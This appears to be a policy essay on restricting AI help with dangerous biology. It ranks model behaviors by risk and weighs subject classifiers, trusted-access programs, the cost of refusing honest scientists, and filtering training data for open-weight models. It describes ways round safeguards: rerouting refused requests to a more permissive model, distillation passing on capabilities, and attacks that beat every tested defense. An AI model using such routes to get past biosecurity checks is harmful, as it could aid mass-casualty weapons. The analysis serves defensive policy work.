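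Severity depends mainly on the subject. Finding an air leak in a fusor may take similar reasoning to finding out why a dangerous virus won't grow, but a mistake about whom to help matters far more with the virus. Anthropic gave this difference in severity as a reason for concentrating on biology in 2025, since a virus can spread far beyond an attacker's first target. It makes sense to first pick the few subjects in which one success could kill very many people, then compare behaviors within them.

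### From published facts to finished work

Models add least when they repeat published facts. *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis's late 2023 analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the barrier to scientific information was low even for beginners, who could learn the basics from school courses, free videos and published papers. Refusing to repeat facts that a search engine finds in seconds barely hinders an attacker, but it gets in the way of students, nurses and journalists. Similarly, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it described the danger as help that people "couldn't have received from other sources". An obscure fact in an old paper deserves more protection because most people would never find it.

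Models help more when they assemble scattered sources. Batalis points out that without a chatbot, people have to find the sources, choose between them and combine them into a plan, often without knowing the scientific terms. Dhiren Barot spent months doing this for his plot. Models now seem to help a good deal with this kind of desk work, judging by the fourfold gain in accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' trial. Refusals would hinder scientists here too, because they routinely summarize the literature. Batalis also raises the risk that people who assumed biological weapons were beyond them may start trying because they believe a chatbot makes it easy, which test scores don't measure.

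Someone who wants a plan corrected normally needs an expert willing to read it. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trials, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans with far fewer critical failures than people with only the internet. The help is uneven, since the later Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on ideas that couldn't work. A plan's purpose is usually clear from its contents, so a developer has a better chance of refusing help with dangerous plans without refusing many legitimate ones.

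A secret group struggles most to get help with failed attempts, because it can't post its results on a forum or show them to a colleague. The best models now outscore most specialists on written troubleshooting questions, but there is weaker evidence that they help in the laboratory. In a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge holds novices back less than many people think. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and basic procedures that mostly work leave little for an adviser to diagnose.

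Support over several weeks combines these kinds of help with a record of what the user has tried, so it comes closest to mentorship. Few people outside professional laboratories have a legitimate need for weeks of help with a dangerous virus, and those laboratories can usually prove who they are. A long project also gives the developer hundreds of messages to judge instead of one.

When a model carries out a task itself as an agent, the user may not need to understand the work at all. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude, in under four weeks, made more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* concludes that Claude can reduce the time and computational expertise that complex scientific tasks require. The weapons cell in Yemen used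 Claude in place of software engineers. All of this work takes place on a computer, however, and Batalis notes that a digital design harms nobody until someone produces it. An agent therefore helps people who already have a laboratory more than it helps a novice.

The table ranks six behaviors within a high-harm subject. The ratings are judgments based on this evidence, because nobody has measured the behaviors side by side.

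| Behavior | Available elsewhere | Gain in chance of success | Cost of refusing | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work as an agent | By recruiting specialists | Large on a computer, small at the bench | Mostly to professionals | Highest |
| Supporting a project over weeks | From a mentor | Possibly large | Mostly to professionals | Highest |
| Diagnosing a failed attempt | Rarely, for people in hiding | Moderate to large | High, since questions look ordinary | High |
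| Correcting a plan | From a willing expert | Moderate to large | Moderate | High |
| Assembling scattered sources | With time and skill | Small to moderate | High | Medium |
| Repeating published facts | Usually | Small | High | Low |

Whether agents or long-term support matter more depends on the user. A trained team that lacks programmers gains most from an agent, while a novice with access to a laboratory gains most from patient, long-term support. The severity of the potential harm is a reason to restrict agents first. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes known weapons held by individuals or small groups from new weapons made by better-resourced teams, which might do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic judged at the time that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help such teams with new weapons, but called this threat inherently uncertain.

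Long-term support may not deserve its high rank. Active Site's participants had eight weeks of help from 2025 models, and their average gain was modest. If a repeat of the study with current models also showed a small gain, long-term support would deserve no more restriction than the single answers that make it up.

### Troubleshooting or information

The argument for restricting troubleshooting first is that it replaces the experienced adviser, who has been the hardest person to find. Documents were already plentiful, but sects, secret programs and lone plotters all had trouble getting experienced people to look at their failures. In the invented example with four requirements, perfect text hardly improved the group's chances, while better diagnosis raised them about fivefold. Diagnosis can also correct other kinds of mistakes, as when a good adviser traces a failed experiment back to a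 wrong plan.

But novices also fail because they choose the wrong approach, as SecureBio and RAND found when they reviewed Active Site's notebooks. Of the 77 people with AI, 31 had plans for the DNA task that could not work, 29 had workable plans, and 17 never asked for materials. Correcting the 31 plans would have raised the whole group's success rate from 16 percent to about 32 percent, if those 31 people had then succeeded at the bench as often as the 29 did. Perfect bench help without better plans would have raised it to 38 percent at most, because only the 29 could have succeeded. The two kinds of help would have helped about equally on this task, although perfect bench help is a much more generous assumption than a correct plan.

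Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, which is another argument for protecting information. If they are right, someone on that route may need little expert help diagnosing problems, and deciding what to do may be one of the few remaining barriers. Restrictions on troubleshooting would then mainly hinder more ambitious projects.

Troubleshooting is also harder to restrict without hurting honest users. A student, a cancer researcher and someone with a dangerous aim could all ask the same question about why their cells keep dying, and nearly everyone who asks it is harmless. A rule against troubleshooting across all of biology would take away one of the most useful things a model does for scientists. Limiting the rule to dangerous subjects would hurt them much less, but it would miss the many ordinary steps that a dangerous project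 shares with harmless ones.

These arguments support restricting both diagnosis and plan correction within a narrow range of subjects. Diagnosis deserves slightly more attention because a group working in secret has fewer substitutes for it, but the DNA task shows that this order could easily change. Outside those subjects, the harm to honest users is a strong reason not to restrict troubleshooting.

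### What developers restrict now

In practice, developers have mostly chosen what to restrict by subject. Anthropic's safeguards began narrow, became very broad, and have since narrowed somewhat. In 2025 the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed classifiers that check conversations in real time among its protections against known weapons, but for new weapons it listed only continued monitoring of what its models could do.

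Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 later that year with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate honest users, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent in its tests. After that, most health questions and ordinary teaching requests went through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development.

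The classifier also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, because Anthropic wants a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Some beneficial research resembles dangerous work. Scientists who develop live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, takes over the conversation. Although the rule restricts requests by subject, its effect partly follows the ranking above. Someone who wants a published fact loses little, because the weaker model probably knows it too, while someone who needs a difficult diagnosis or a long piece of expert work loses more. The method works only while the weaker model is too weak to be dangerous, and each generation of fallback models is likely to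 be better than the last.

OpenAI also began with a precaution when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to the product's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and activated the matching safeguards without definitive evidence that it could help a novice. OpenAI's later models run behind filters that block hazardous biology requests. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with those filters switched off. OpenAI first released that model only to a limited set of trusted organizations.

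*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning Google DeepMind gave in May 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company expected that revisions within a few months could reach its critical level for helping novices do harm. Gemini has changed a great deal since then, and a forecast of what a model might be able to do doesn't show which biology requests Gemini 4 refuses.

### Five cases of expert work

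The strongest evidence about the limits of classifiers comes from biologists who used Claude. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases in which its models' help could support biological weapons development. The researchers were working scientists who used Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it, several of them for state-supported research. Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm.

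| Research | What Claude helped with | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application, then editing | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
| Bird flu in mammals | Weeks of planning, analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Let it through |
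| Animal venoms | A catalog of molecules and software to improve them | Mostly let it through |
| Toxins | Redesign by computer and progress reports | Mostly let it through |

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic considers the help mainly clerical because the models involved could not do expert-level biology. If that is right, the classifiers made a mentor-like relationship less valuable but did not end it. Refusals are also much less effective when a competitor's model will answer. In the case of the mosquito-borne virus, when Claude refused requests, the researchers' platform sent them to another company's more permissive model.

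The poxvirus application shows why intent is hard to judge. The project set out to find genes whose removal would weaken a virus, a sensible step toward a vaccine. But knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or transfer that ability. The venom research also had a medical aim, developing painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalog included molecules that could paralyze people. A drug developer and a weapons program could make identical requests for technical help with such work.

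Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. The venom and toxin cases are less direct evidence for this than they seem, because Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and by design they let most of the venom and toxin work through. A broader classifier could have stopped that work, but it would also have stopped other scientists from doing the same work to develop medicines. Anthropic's conclusion still holds, because changing which subjects a classifier blocks doesn't tell developers what a user intends.

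The cases provide little information about novices, whose intentions may be easier to recognize. Anthropic suggests that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated. It also chose these cases because they were notable. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and apparently not dangerous.

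### Checking the user instead of the question

Trusted access addresses this problem by making the decision depend on who is asking. Anthropic was doing this on a small scale by May 2025, with staff manually checking the legitimacy, policy compliance and information security of organizations that wanted access without the classifiers. The company now sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 has safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos 5.2 goes only to vetted organizations. Life scientists apply through a verification program, and by default Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

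OpenAI has two levels of access for biologists. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's main models. Organizations must prove their identity, describe a research purpose that fits their mission, put someone in charge of handling insider threats, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

The higher level gives access to a specialized model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI vets customers beforehand, monitors them afterward and withdraws access if necessary, but it does not block the model's answers in real time. On a test about how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the results, Rosalind scored 63 percent and the general model it came from scored 56 percent. Vetted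 scientists therefore get more of the troubleshooting help that would be most worrying if malicious users had it.

Monitoring after the fact works better for long-term support than for single facts. A reviewer has many chances to notice a project that needs weeks of diagnosis and stop the rest of the help, but withdrawing access the day after a model supplies a missing fact doesn't take the fact back. This is another reason to treat the two differently, since developers can allow long-term support to more people if they watch for misuse and act quickly.

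Vetting can also fail. The bird flu researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution. In the Soviet program, according to Anthropic, thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even their honest answers about its purpose would have been misleading. The Army biodefense researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed an identity check. Trusted access can greatly reduce how many people get the strongest help, but it can't ensure that all of them are trustworthy.

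It also burdens honest users. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that people who verify their identity may have to submit a scan of an official document, or a photo or video of their face. A university can supply the paperwork more easily than a community laboratory or a scientist between jobs. Access that depends on institutional checks could therefore widen the gap between well-connected researchers and everyone else.

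Outsiders have few ways to check whether developers set these restrictions at the right level. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for relying largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had let outside organizations review the model for several other dangers, but it disclosed no such review for chemical and biological risks. The paper recommends independent verification, which would also help show whether a restriction was stricter than necessary.

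### The cost of refusing too much

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks honest people, because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives ten million biology questions and ten come from people planning an attack. If a classifier catches nine of those ten and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, it blocks about 100,000 honest questions, or roughly 11,000 for each dangerous one it catches. Cutting the wrong refusals by 85 percent, without missing any more dangerous questions, would bring this down to about 1,700.

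Whether it is worth refusing 11,000 honest requests to stop one dangerous one depends on how much the dangerous user would have gained. If stopping that request lowers the chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, it prevents ten deaths on average, or one for every 1,100 honest requests refused. If the user could easily find the same help elsewhere, the chance might fall by only 1 in 10 million, and preventing one death would take about 110,000 refusals. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether other sources are available. A refusal can be annoying for a student but far more serious for a doctor with an urgent question or a laboratory developing a vaccine.

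A small drop in a model's average score can hide a large loss for some researchers. On a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, a difference that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. Yet a virologist may find that the model refuses a large part of a day's work, while an astronomer never notices the safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Overly broad refusals may also push honest scientists toward models with weaker protections, where nobody would notice the few dangerous users among them.

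### Removing knowledge from the model

Classifiers and vetting work only when a company runs the model. Developers of open-weight models, which people can download and modify, therefore need restrictions built into the model. One option is to leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used a list of key terms to flag documents about potentially dangerous biology. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which cut the main training data by between 8 and 9 percent. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

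The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects but showed no loss on general tests. They still did poorly on those questions after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner. This is a very good result for a restriction on facts, because it has almost no effect on honest users outside the removed subjects.

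Filtering does not stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. An additional safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects, reduced this ability. No combination of defenses withstood every attack the researchers tried. They remark that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can search for a document can read it without the model. This is true of a simple fact, but less so when the person needs help understanding or adapting the document, or working out why following it failed.

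Filtering training data probably removes facts more effectively than it removes the ability to troubleshoot. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of the ability to explain a failed experiment comes from ordinary biology and general reasoning, which developers want to keep. Their experiment can't confirm this difference, because it tested knowledge with multiple-choice and fill-in questions and used models much weaker than current ones. But if the distinction holds, filtering will be most effective against providing facts, the behavior at the bottom of the ranking.

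Filtering can still keep novices from becoming dangerous if their main problem is choosing what to do. It could also support trusted access, in which a company leaves hazardous knowledge out of its model and keeps it in a database that only vetted users can consult. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for models that stay on a company's own computers.

Open-weight models also acquire abilities from closed ones through distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reports that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological tasks even when the answers it learned from contained little biology, and that Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but the finding is plausible because better reasoning is useful in every subject.

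O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months. A closed model's refusal may therefore delay someone by only that long before they can get similar help from an unmonitored open model. The delay is most useful if governments and laboratories use it to strengthen protections that don't depend on the model, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Developers of open-weight models must decide before release what to restrict. They can remove many hazardous facts by then, but they have no comparable way to remove patient, general troubleshooting without making the model worse for everyone.
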